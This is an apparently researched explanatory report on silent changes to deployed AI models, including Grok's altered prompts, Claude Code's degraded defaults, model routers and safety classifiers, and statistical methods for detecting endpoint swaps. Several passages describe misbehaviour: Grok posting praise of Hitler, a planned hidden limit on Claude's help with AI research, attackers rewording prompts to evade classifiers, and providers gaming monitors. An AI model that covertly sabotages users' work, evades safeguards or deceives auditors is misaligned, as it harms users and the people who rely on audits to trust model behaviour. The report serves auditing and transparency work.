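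Grok's successor, Grok 4, soon had a related problem. It searched the internet when asked for its surname, found the jokes about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July that xAI had changed the prompts again and published the difference. The surname answer could have changed without any action by xAI, because it depended on what other people had written on the web. The contents of the web on the day of a test are effectively part of the configuration of a model that searches before it answers.

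These incidents were much easier to notice than Claude's. One post praising Hitler shows that something is badly wrong, whereas it takes hundreds of trials to establish a slightly higher rate of coding mistakes. But fast detection didn't prevent the harm, because Grok had already posted the replies in public. An earlier safety test of the same model would not have protected anyone either, because nobody had tested it with the instructions it was now following.

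### Results from an API and results from a product

The prompt altered in May was for the bot that replies on X. A safety tester using Grok through xAI's API that day, with their own system prompt, would probably have noticed nothing unusual. Similarly, results from testing Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API in March 2026 still described the API well, but Claude Code users were by then getting medium effort by default.

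In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's own API was the worst affected, and the same models worked almost normally on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's current promise about model identifiers would not have covered the two faults in the request router and the sampling logic. The 2026 changes also reached developers who used the Agent SDK, so "the API was not impacted" does not mean that all software built on Claude was unaffected.

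A benchmark can reveal such differences by listing the whole configuration. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which measures how code quality declines as an AI system extends a program, lists the model, harness, effort level and harness version for each result. Under its strictest measure, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14.29% of 196 checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra solved 16.33%, a difference of four checkpoints. The two models also ran in different versions of Codex, but a reader who saw only the model names would attribute the whole difference to the models.

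### Intent, and what outsiders could check

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026 it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both statements are compatible with everything it disclosed, but the second is narrower than it may sound. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort to gain speed, although its own tests had shown a small loss of intelligence. This left the model unchanged but made the product a little worse at hard tasks.

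Many users did not believe the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Others suspected that it was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to answer the magazine's detailed questions on the record. By then the company had reversed the effort change and fixed the caching bug.

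The available figures don't settle the argument. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's figure was far lower, at 3%, but it measured the effect of one instruction on one evaluation, while Kennedy's team counted defects and unfinished tasks in its own work. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1, but that comparison is weak evidence of whether Claude Code declined in March.

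Motives are even harder to check. Deleting old reasoning and thinking less both save computing power, whatever the reason, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ called latency "a convenient excuse". Outsiders can't see Anthropic's server load or internal discussions. They would need evidence that quality fell when demand was high. Even that wouldn't prove intent, because the 2025 account describes at least one bug that depended on batch size.

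Users could check some of the technical facts themselves. Anthropic publishes a changelog for Claude Code, and a single command displays the installed version. Users could also see and change their effort level. Some had worked out how to patch Claude Code's system prompt, so they could read its instructions. One Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief remained there after Anthropic said it had removed the limit. Anthropic also keeps a public archive of its chat apps' system prompts that goes back to July 2024. *329 posts tagged “claude”* (Willison, 2026) calls Anthropic the only major lab to publish such prompts, which overlooks xAI's. But the archive covers the chat apps, so it would not have shown a new line in Claude Code's prompt.

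Outsiders can also test the product itself, as the company Marginlab does by running 50 programming tasks a day in the unmodified Claude Code program. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant on one day's results, 4.8 on a week's and 2.3 on a month's. A tracker like this could have detected the lower effort setting if it ran at the default effort and the pass rate fell by more than about two points. It would almost certainly have missed the caching bug, because its sessions don't sit idle for an hour. The length limit lasted four days, enough for about 200 tasks, which would put the threshold at six to seven points, about twice the drop Anthropic found.

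## Requests answered by a different model than the one chosen

In August 2025 some requests to Claude reached the wrong servers by accident. Providers also send requests to a different model on purpose, using a router. A typical router contains a classifier, a small model that scores each message on, for example, how difficult it is or how likely it is to be dangerous. Messages that score above a threshold go to one model, and the rest go to another. When Google redirected a version name, every request for that name went to the same new model, whereas with a router one name covers several models and the input determines which of them answers.

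### The GPT-5 router

Many ChatGPT users first noticed this kind of routing in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, which they had assumed was a single model. According to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), GPT-5 comprised a main model, a slower reasoning model, smaller versions of both and a "pro" version of the reasoning model. Altman presented the router as a replacement for a menu of models that had become a "very confusing mess".

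Customers complained about uneven answers and a loss of control, and within days OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing. That fix alone could have made early reviews outdated, because people who tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT before and after it were testing different mixtures of models, even if none of the models had changed. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that one advantage of routing systems is that a provider can upgrade one piece at a time, so more changes of this kind were to be expected.

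The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon let users choose a mode. But even in "Thinking" mode, ChatGPT switched to the smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini after 3,000 messages in a week.

### Sensitive messages to GPT-4o

OpenAI also began using its router for safety. In early September 2025 it announced that conversations showing signs of "acute distress" would go to reasoning models. Late that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o found that another model was answering some of their emotional messages. On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had started testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the router switched models temporarily, message by message,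 and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI had disclosed the general plan but not when the test would start, and it had described a narrower trigger than the one Turley now gave. The Decoder noted that users got no notice when a switch happened. Asking ChatGPT which model was answering was a poor substitute for notice, because a user had to suspect a switch first. The question was also a new message, which the router could send to a different model from the one that wrote the earlier answer. Turley did not say whether ChatGPT could identify the model behind an earlier reply.

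Users tried to work out the trigger themselves. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and found a model called gpt-5-chat-safety named in the data behind some replies. GPT-5 handled a plain request to condense the last answer, but a similar request that opened with praise and addressed the chatbot by a pet name went to the safety model. Lex took this as proof that the router reacted to emotional framing and not to risk. The explanation is worth testing, but it rests on one pair of messages, sent at different points in one user's conversations.

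On 3 October OpenAI switched sensitive messages from a reasoning model to GPT-5 Instant, which was faster. It had trained Instant to respond better to distress and reported that it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. Someone who repeatedly tested how GPT-4o in ChatGPT handled distress could therefore have got answers from GPT-4o in the summer, a reasoning model in late September and the updated GPT-5 Instant in October, even with GPT-4o selected every time.

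There was a good safety reason for this. GPT-4o was the model that became overly flattering in April 2025, and many people who were attached to it used it for emotional support. A router can protect them immediately, without retraining the old model or withdrawing it from everyone. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update, which reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). That figure measures the improvement in ChatGPT's default model, so it doesn't show how much the router helped GPT-4o's users.

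Labels showing which model had replied apparently came later. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user described seeing the line "GPT‑5 was used to respond to this message" while the menu still showed GPT-4o. If the post is accurate, a tester could by then record the switch for each reply without asking.

### From partial withdrawal to the end of 2026

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically routing harder questions from Free and Go users to the Thinking model. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. OpenAI's notice of the change did not mention the safety router. GPT-5.2 was released the same day, so a comparison of free ChatGPT before and after that date mixes the effect of a new model with the effect of less reasoning. A fall in mathematics scores, for example, would not show that GPT-5.2 was worse at mathematics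 than its predecessor.

Paying customers kept automatic switching, but by mid-2026 they could turn it off, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, administrators of company accounts could make the automatic mode use a smaller reasoning model, so employees of two companies could choose "Auto", ask the same question and get answers from different models. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not offer it in the model menu, so these users could not select it to test it.

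A model name that a user deliberately chooses can cover more than one model. In early December 2026, "GPT-6" in ChatGPT meant GPT-6 Sol at the ordinary thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the "Pro" level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains this, as well as the model switches that occur after a user reaches a usage limit. It does not mention routing for emotional messages, so it is unclear whether that still happens. The original dispute ended in February 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

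### Where flagged and overflow requests go

Most automatic switches now happen because a safety classifier has flagged the request or the customer has reached a limit. The table draws on OpenAI's help page and its rules on cybersecurity checks, and on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and two of its help articles, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The Codex entry comes from *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* and dates from April 2026.

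| Request | What happens | What the user or developer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, usage limit reached | Another model may continue; on the $200 plan, GPT-5.6 Thinking replaces GPT-6 Pro | When the limit resets, if known; OpenAI's help page promises no label on the reply |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.6, risky biology or cybersecurity | Refusal or extra checks | Not specified |
| Codex, suspicious cybersecurity | GPT-5.2 answers | A notice, and the model's name in the logs |
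| OpenAI API, suspicious cybersecurity | An error, sometimes with temporary loss of access | An error code, cyber_policy |
| Claude apps, flagged topic | A less capable Opus model answers, or the request fails | A notice, and a label on the reply |
| Claude API, flagged topic | Refusal, unless the developer has set up a fallback | A refusal marker, or the name of the model that answered |
| Claude API, overload or rate limit | An error | The error |

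In Claude's apps, the model that answers a flagged question depends on the topic and the model the user chose. If the user chose Claude Fable 5, flagged biology questions go to Opus 5 and flagged hacking questions go to Opus 4.8. If the user chose Opus 5, flagged hacking questions also go to Opus 4.8, but biology questions stay with Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so flagged biology questions sent to it are switched to another model.

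A switch can also last beyond the message that caused it. Claude's apps stay on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. In the API, once a fallback model set up by the developer takes over a conversation, Anthropic sends later messages straight to that model for about an hour. After several flags, Codex can send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user gets the restriction lifted. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* counts dozens of reports of legitimate work triggering the classifier, so a security researcher could end up with the weaker model for all their Codex requests.

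Whether users learn of a switch can also depend on the company whose software they use to reach the model. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a customer of the code editor Cursor suspected that Opus was writing some of the answers. The reply confirmed that this could happen, even partway through an answer, while the editor still showed Fable 5. It described the switch as Anthropic's decision. Under Anthropic's current rules, however, developers who use the API get fallbacks only if they ask for them, and the response names the model that answered. If those rules already applied, Cursor had chosen to allow the switch and had the information it needed to tell users about it.

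### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic first planned a less visible safeguard for requests for help developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. According to the system card for Fable 5, the model would still answer these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Fortune (2026) reported in June that these would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing the restriction through safeguards avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms.

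In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) reports that after an outcry, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison welcomed this but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. By autumn, the apps visibly switched such requests to another model, and the API refused them under a separate refusal category.

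The hidden version would have been worse for testers than a switch to another model. Checking the model's name would not have exposed the problem, because the name would have been correct. A benchmark of AI research tasks would have produced a believable score that was too low, and nobody outside Anthropic could have identified which answers to discard. The 0.03% figure is not very reassuring here, because a benchmark on the restricted subject might trigger the safeguard far more often than ordinary traffic does.

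### What a test of a mixture measures

Suppose a router sends 5% of everyday messages to a strict model B and leaves the rest to model A, which the users chose. A tester runs 1,000 safety prompts. Because they concern the very subjects the classifier looks for, 600 of them go to B. B handles 95% of these acceptably, and A handles 90% of the other 400 acceptably. The product's score is

$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 90\% = 93\%.$$

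B produced 60% of the answers behind this score, but A produces 95% of the answers that users see. The score also doesn't measure how A would have handled the 600 prompts it never received. If A had answered 70% of them acceptably, it would have scored 78% on the whole test.

Now the provider raises the classifier's threshold, perhaps because users have complained about needless switches. Only 400 of the test prompts still go to B, and the 200 that score between the old and new thresholds go to A. If A handles 70% of those 200 acceptably, compared with 95% for B, the product's score falls from 93% to 88% even though neither model has changed.

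Reporting the two models separately only partly solves the problem. B's score stays at 95%, but A's falls from 90% to about 83% because its share of the test now includes 200 harder prompts. To find out whether A itself has changed, the tester has to compare its answers to the 400 prompts it received both times, which requires a record of which model answered each prompt.

Real safety tests concentrate on difficult cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes its tests for mental health and emotional reliance as "deliberately intended to be challenging" and warns that their error rates are not representative of average traffic. An outsider could try to correct for this by weighting each model's results by its share of everyday traffic (5% and 95% in the example). But providers rarely publish these shares, and the correction would work only if the test prompts routed to each model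 resembled what users write.

Classifiers can change while the models stay the same. On 6 August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Fable 5 in its own apps and API, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Earlier measurements of how often Fable 5 answers biology questions may therefore no longer apply, and for a time the result could depend on whose service the tester used.

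Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and a user's stored memories along with the prompt, so two people can send the same words and reach different models. Because a switch lasts, if a test is run in a single conversation, one flagged question can result in Opus answering the rest.

### Labels and the option to fail

The most useful safeguard for testers is an option to stop when the chosen model doesn't answer, such as the one in Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that a refusal typically scores zero by default, so it looks the same as a failure to solve the task. Testers can instead make the run report an error, or allow a fallback and have Inspect record which model produced each answer. The fallback setting works only on Anthropic's own API. On other clouds Inspect ignores it with a warning, so the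 same test can produce answers from two models on Anthropic's API and zeros for refusals elsewhere.

A hacking benchmark can therefore give at least three results for Fable 5. With fallbacks on, the score reflects what a customer can get done with the product. If refusals count as zero, it reflects what Fable 5 itself will do for that customer. Testing the model without its safeguards would show what Fable 5 could do for someone who got past the classifier, but ordinary customers don't have that access.

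Switching models may serve an ordinary user better than returning an error. Someone in distress who gets a careful answer from another model is much better off than someone who gets none, and a programmer whose harmless question is wrongly flagged can keep working. If the switch is labeled, users keep these benefits and also know why the tone or quality has changed.

Labels can help attackers by showing which requests the classifier catches, so an attacker can reword a message until the notice disappears. Anthropic evidently takes such probing seriously, since it charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. But a refusal reveals much the same information. An attacker may also recognise an unlabelled switch from the weaker answer, so hiding the switch does most harm to people who aren't looking for it.

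Letting users choose to have a flagged request fail, rather than go automatically to another model, need not weaken the protection. When users of Claude's apps turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. Fable 5 still doesn't answer the flagged request, and the user knows this.

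## Monitoring 189 endpoints for unannounced changes

The label on a rerouted answer and the model name in an API response both come from the provider. Outsiders who want independent evidence of a change have to get it from the model's answers, and they have to start collecting them before the change because they can't sample the old model afterward. Benchmarks are an expensive way to do this. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it was spending $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues found a signal that costs cents a year to monitor. They used it to check 189 endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months between June and December 2025, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints.

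### One letter in, one token out

Some APIs return, along with each token, the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates for that position. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and keep those log probabilities. The values wobble between identical requests, for the same rounding reasons that make answers vary at temperature zero, so checking whether two lists match exactly would be useless. The researchers instead repeat the request to form a sample, and collect a second sample later. They average each candidate's log probability over each sample, and take the mean absolute difference between the averages:

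$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of candidate tokens in either sample, and *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of candidate *i*. A candidate missing from one response's list gets the lowest log probability on that list.

Suppose there are only two candidates, "=" and "y", and a tester sends three requests on Monday and three on Tuesday:

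| | Log probability of "=" | Average | Log probability of "y" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −1.60, −1.58, −1.62 | −1.60 |
| Tuesday | −0.70, −0.71, −0.69 | −0.70 | −1.20, −1.19, −1.21 | −1.20 |

The averages differ by 0.20 for "=" and by 0.40 for "y", so *S* is 0.30. In ordinary probabilities, "=" fell from about 61% to 50% and "y" rose from 20% to 30%.

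To see whether chance could produce a difference this large, the tester pools all six responses and splits them at random into two groups of three. If nothing changed overnight, the days are interchangeable, and random splits should often give a difference as large as the real one. But of the 20 possible splits, only the real one and the same split with the groups swapped reach an *S* of 0.30. Grouping Monday's third response with Tuesday's last two, for example, gives only about 0.09. The p-value is the share of splits that give at least the observed difference, so here it is 2/20, or 10%, which is the lowest value possible with three requests a day. With ten requests in each sample, there are 184,756 splits, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

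A single-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning, quantization and similar changes usually alter all of a model's weights, so the effect shows up even on a prompt unrelated to the update's purpose. Prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about 1% better. The method could still miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

### Accuracy and cost

To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned the models on as little as one example, deleted some of the weights, or added random noise. They then compared their method with two rivals:

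| Method | What it compares | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | Share of correct answers to each question | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices.

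Log probability tracking may not be more accurate overall than the algebra questions, since the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.86 to 0.96 against 0.80 to 0.94). But it clearly costs less, by a factor of about 2,400, and detects smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra questions needed one in 16 and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model far less. The comparison somewhat disadvantages model equality testing, which was designed mainly to detect larger changes than those Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark focuses on.

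### The suspected changes

For the live monitoring, the researchers compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, moving the comparison forward an hour at a time. They counted a change only when *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A p-value would have been impractical because, over the survey's roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, a 1% threshold would have produced about 3,750 false alarms even if no model had ever changed.

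Because the rule is strict, the 37 suspected changes include only fairly large shifts. An *S* of 1.0 implies that the candidates' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule would have missed the toy example, with its *S* of 0.30, and probably most of the tiny updates that the method caught in the laboratory.

An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.

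| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
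| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The other three were one to xAI's Grok 4 and, evidently, the two on Microsoft's Azure cloud, one of which affected OpenAI's GPT-4o. Open-weight models received most of the monitoring, but that explains only part of the imbalance. If Azure's four endpoints all served closed models, the rate was about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year for open-weight models and 0.27 for closed ones. Chauvin and colleagues remark that users might reasonably expect more stability from open weights. The published file does stay the same, but each host chooses its own chips, number format and serving software, and can change them at any time.

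The researchers had no independent record of what had changed. In June and July 2025 they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

Some of the changes may not have mattered to anyone. On one Chutes endpoint, the candidate tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. On Crusoe's copy of DeepSeek R1, a different token became the most likely one. That looks more serious, but the monitoring can't show whether the model got better or worse at anything. Testers can use it to decide when an expensive benchmark is worth rerunning. Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine, but that providers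 should disclose them so users can check their own applications.

### What 0.86 changes a year means

If changes strike an endpoint independently and at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the chance of a year without any is

$$P(\text{no change in a year}) = e^{-\lambda}.$$

At the overall rate of 0.86, the chance of an unchanged year is 42%, so a typical endpoint from this survey would more likely than not change at least once within a year of being tested. At Fireworks' rate of 2.2, the chance is only 11%.

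Monitoring found no changes to OpenAI's endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years, but a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year is compatible with that result. With a true rate of *r*, the chance of seeing no changes is *e*^(−6.9*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is 0.43. At that rate, about a third of endpoints would change within a year. OpenAI's endpoints still seem steadier than average, since the chance of seeing no changes at the average rate of 0.86 would have been 0.3%. Monitoring also found no changes at Hyperbolic, but this is much weaker evidence because it covered only 1.8 endpoint-years. An average provider would have had about a one in five chance of the same result.

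These calculations assume that changes are independent, but there are good reasons to doubt this. DeepSeek V3 at Fireworks and Hermes 4 at Nebius each changed three times. Two of the 37 changes occurred on free endpoints and also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models. Providers may well upgrade their serving software for many models at once. If changes cluster on a few unstable endpoints, more than 42% of endpoints will go a year without changing.

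Clustering would weaken the evidence about OpenAI. In the extreme case, where the company always changed all its endpoints together, the 19 that the researchers watched would count as one system observed for about four months, and as many as eight changes a year would remain possible. The yearly figures are also extrapolations, because the researchers watched the average endpoint for only about 83 days.

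OpenAI's own metadata suggests far less stability. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied the system_fingerprint field, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served a request. They sent identical requests to six model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 values. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and even the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129. Chauvin and colleagues had seen no change in that snapshot in the second half of 2025.

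Both results can be right. OpenAI doesn't publish what the field means, and many different server configurations could run the same weights and give nearly the same probabilities. The fingerprints show that OpenAI's infrastructure changes constantly under a fixed model name, but not whether or how much the answers change. They change too often for a tester to use them as a warning that the answers have changed. OpenAI has also deprecated the field.

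### Who is outside the survey

OpenRouter is a gateway that gives one account access to models at more than 60 providers. When Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints listed there, 710 responded, and only 164 of those (23%) returned log probabilities. The survey's ten providers do not include Anthropic or Google, so it does not cover the faults in Claude that summer or the redirected Gemini names. It also covers only APIs, so it would not have detected a new system prompt in ChatGPT.

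Providers can make such monitoring harder, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. This makes each check through OpenRouter more expensive. A provider could also recognise the hourly prompt "x" and keep answering it with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

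Developers' terms of service may also be an obstacle to monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that six of nine model developers restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention it explicitly. The other five, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, forbid certain competing uses in language that might extend to benchmarking, so an academic monitor can't be sure its tests are allowed.

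### Detecting changes from text alone

In February 2026 Chauvin and colleagues published a method called B3IT, which needs no log probabilities. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the leading token's score is ahead by *δ*, then at temperature *T* its share of the two tokens' combined probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}.$$

When two tokens are exactly tied, each comes up half the time. Suppose an update then raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and the other token almost never appears.

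Exact ties ought to be extremely rare, but rounding and variation between runs produce many near-ties that behave like exact ones. To find them, the researchers send thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that don't always get the same first token. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts. At every later check, they send each prompt three more times and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. On the altered models from the laboratory, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year, while model equality testing reached 0.61 at its best setting for a similar price.

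The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 inexpensive endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 survey. The higher rate doesn't mean that providers had begun to change their models more often, because the two studies covered different endpoints and defined a change differently. With only eight changes, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.7.

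One of the eight has a public explanation. According to its changelog, the host Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights, on 29 January 2026. The announcement means this was not strictly a silent update, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have had no other warning. The DeepSeek V3 endpoints at two other hosts also changed during those weeks. The researchers suspect a swap similar to Together's redirect of the same model to DeepSeek V3.1 on 23 January.

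Even this method works only if the API allows a very low temperature and shows the first token. It failed on two of OpenAI's open-weight models hosted by Amazon, because Amazon hid the start of the models' reasoning. In their present form, neither of the two cheap methods works on GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't provide log probabilities or let users set the temperature.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes *Stability Monitor*, a system that requires less of the API but needs many more requests. Every few hours it sends about 800 short requests, converts the answers into vectors that represent their content, and compares the spread of those vectors with that of an earlier set. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new serving software or a new number format at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a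 drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored one version of the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several hosts. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable, while nearly every check at DeepInfra detected a change. It is hard to infer the number of updates from a result like DeepInfra's, because the outputs of an endpoint that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware may never stabilize.

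The following month the system flagged a change at the host Parasail. Others had declined to explain such changes, but Parasail said that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider. This confirms that the system had detected a real change, and shows that the cause can be ordinary. A tester would have little reason to distrust old safety results after such a move, but might need to repeat speed measurements.

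### Comparing a host with the published weights

An endpoint can stay stable and still serve a different model from the one advertised. For open-weight models, an outsider can check this by downloading the weights, running the model, and comparing its answers with the endpoint's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for 31 endpoints at nine hosts of Meta's Llama models.

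Their test looks at how alike pairs of answers to the same prompt are, measured by the number of positions at which both have the same character. Let *k*(A, A) be the average likeness of two answers from the original model, *k*(B, B) that of two answers from the host, and *k*(A, B) that of one answer from each. The distance between the two models is then

$$D = k(A,A) + k(B,B) - 2\,k(A,B).$$

If the average similarity is 12 between two answers from the original model, 14 between two answers from the host, and 10 between one answer from each, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Gao and colleagues repeatedly compared the original model with itself to judge how large a distance chance could produce.

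In simulations with 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical altered model about three times in four. The alterations included quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). An audit of a real endpoint cost less than a dollar.

In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed with all four Llama models, Amazon Bedrock with three, Groq with two, and Fireworks and Replicate with one each. Azure, DeepInfra, Anyscale and Together AI passed every test. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original's, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider in the audit saw the results before publication. The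 code is public, so others can repeat the test.

A failed test doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Someone relying on a Llama benchmark still had good reason to rerun it on Perplexity's version, since the published score was for a model that behaved noticeably differently.

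The same test works for closed models if the official API supplies the reference answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to unofficial resellers and found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official API on two mathematics and science benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test would not certify a reseller, because it covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

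### When only some requests go to another model

A dishonest host can try to avoid detection by sending only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, finds that this is very hard to detect because honest hosts also differ from one another. They choose different default temperatures, penalise repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. The company adjusted model equality testing and a newer test, from Zhu, Ye and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2026), to tolerate such settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test ever detected a host that replaced 10% of its answers.

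This casts some doubt on the Llama audit. Gao and colleagues allowed for two number formats but not for repetition penalties or added instructions, so some of the 11 failures may come from honest hosts with unusual defaults. The practical conclusion for testers is much the same, though, because a benchmark result from one host may not hold for another, whatever the reason.

API-TAIL's own method runs each answer through a local copy of the promised model and measures how unlikely that model was to produce it. It first corrects for shifts that affect all the answers, such as a higher temperature, and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. When a host used a different model for 10% of answers, the method caught it from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was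 the previous version of the same Qwen model, it caught none of the hosts that replaced 10% of answers and only 7% of those that replaced a quarter.

The live version of log probability tracking would also have difficulty detecting changes that affect only some requests. Suppose a tenth of requests go to a model whose log probabilities differ by 5 on average, which is an enormous difference. The daily average would move by only 0.5, half the shift Chauvin and colleagues required. Their survey would therefore probably have missed a routing fault like the one that affected at most 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

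All these tests also assume that the provider isn't trying to defeat them. Ristea and Mavroudis cite Will Cai and colleagues, who compared how such tests perform when the provider is, and concluded that software-only methods are unreliable when the substitution is subtle.

### Proof of which model ran
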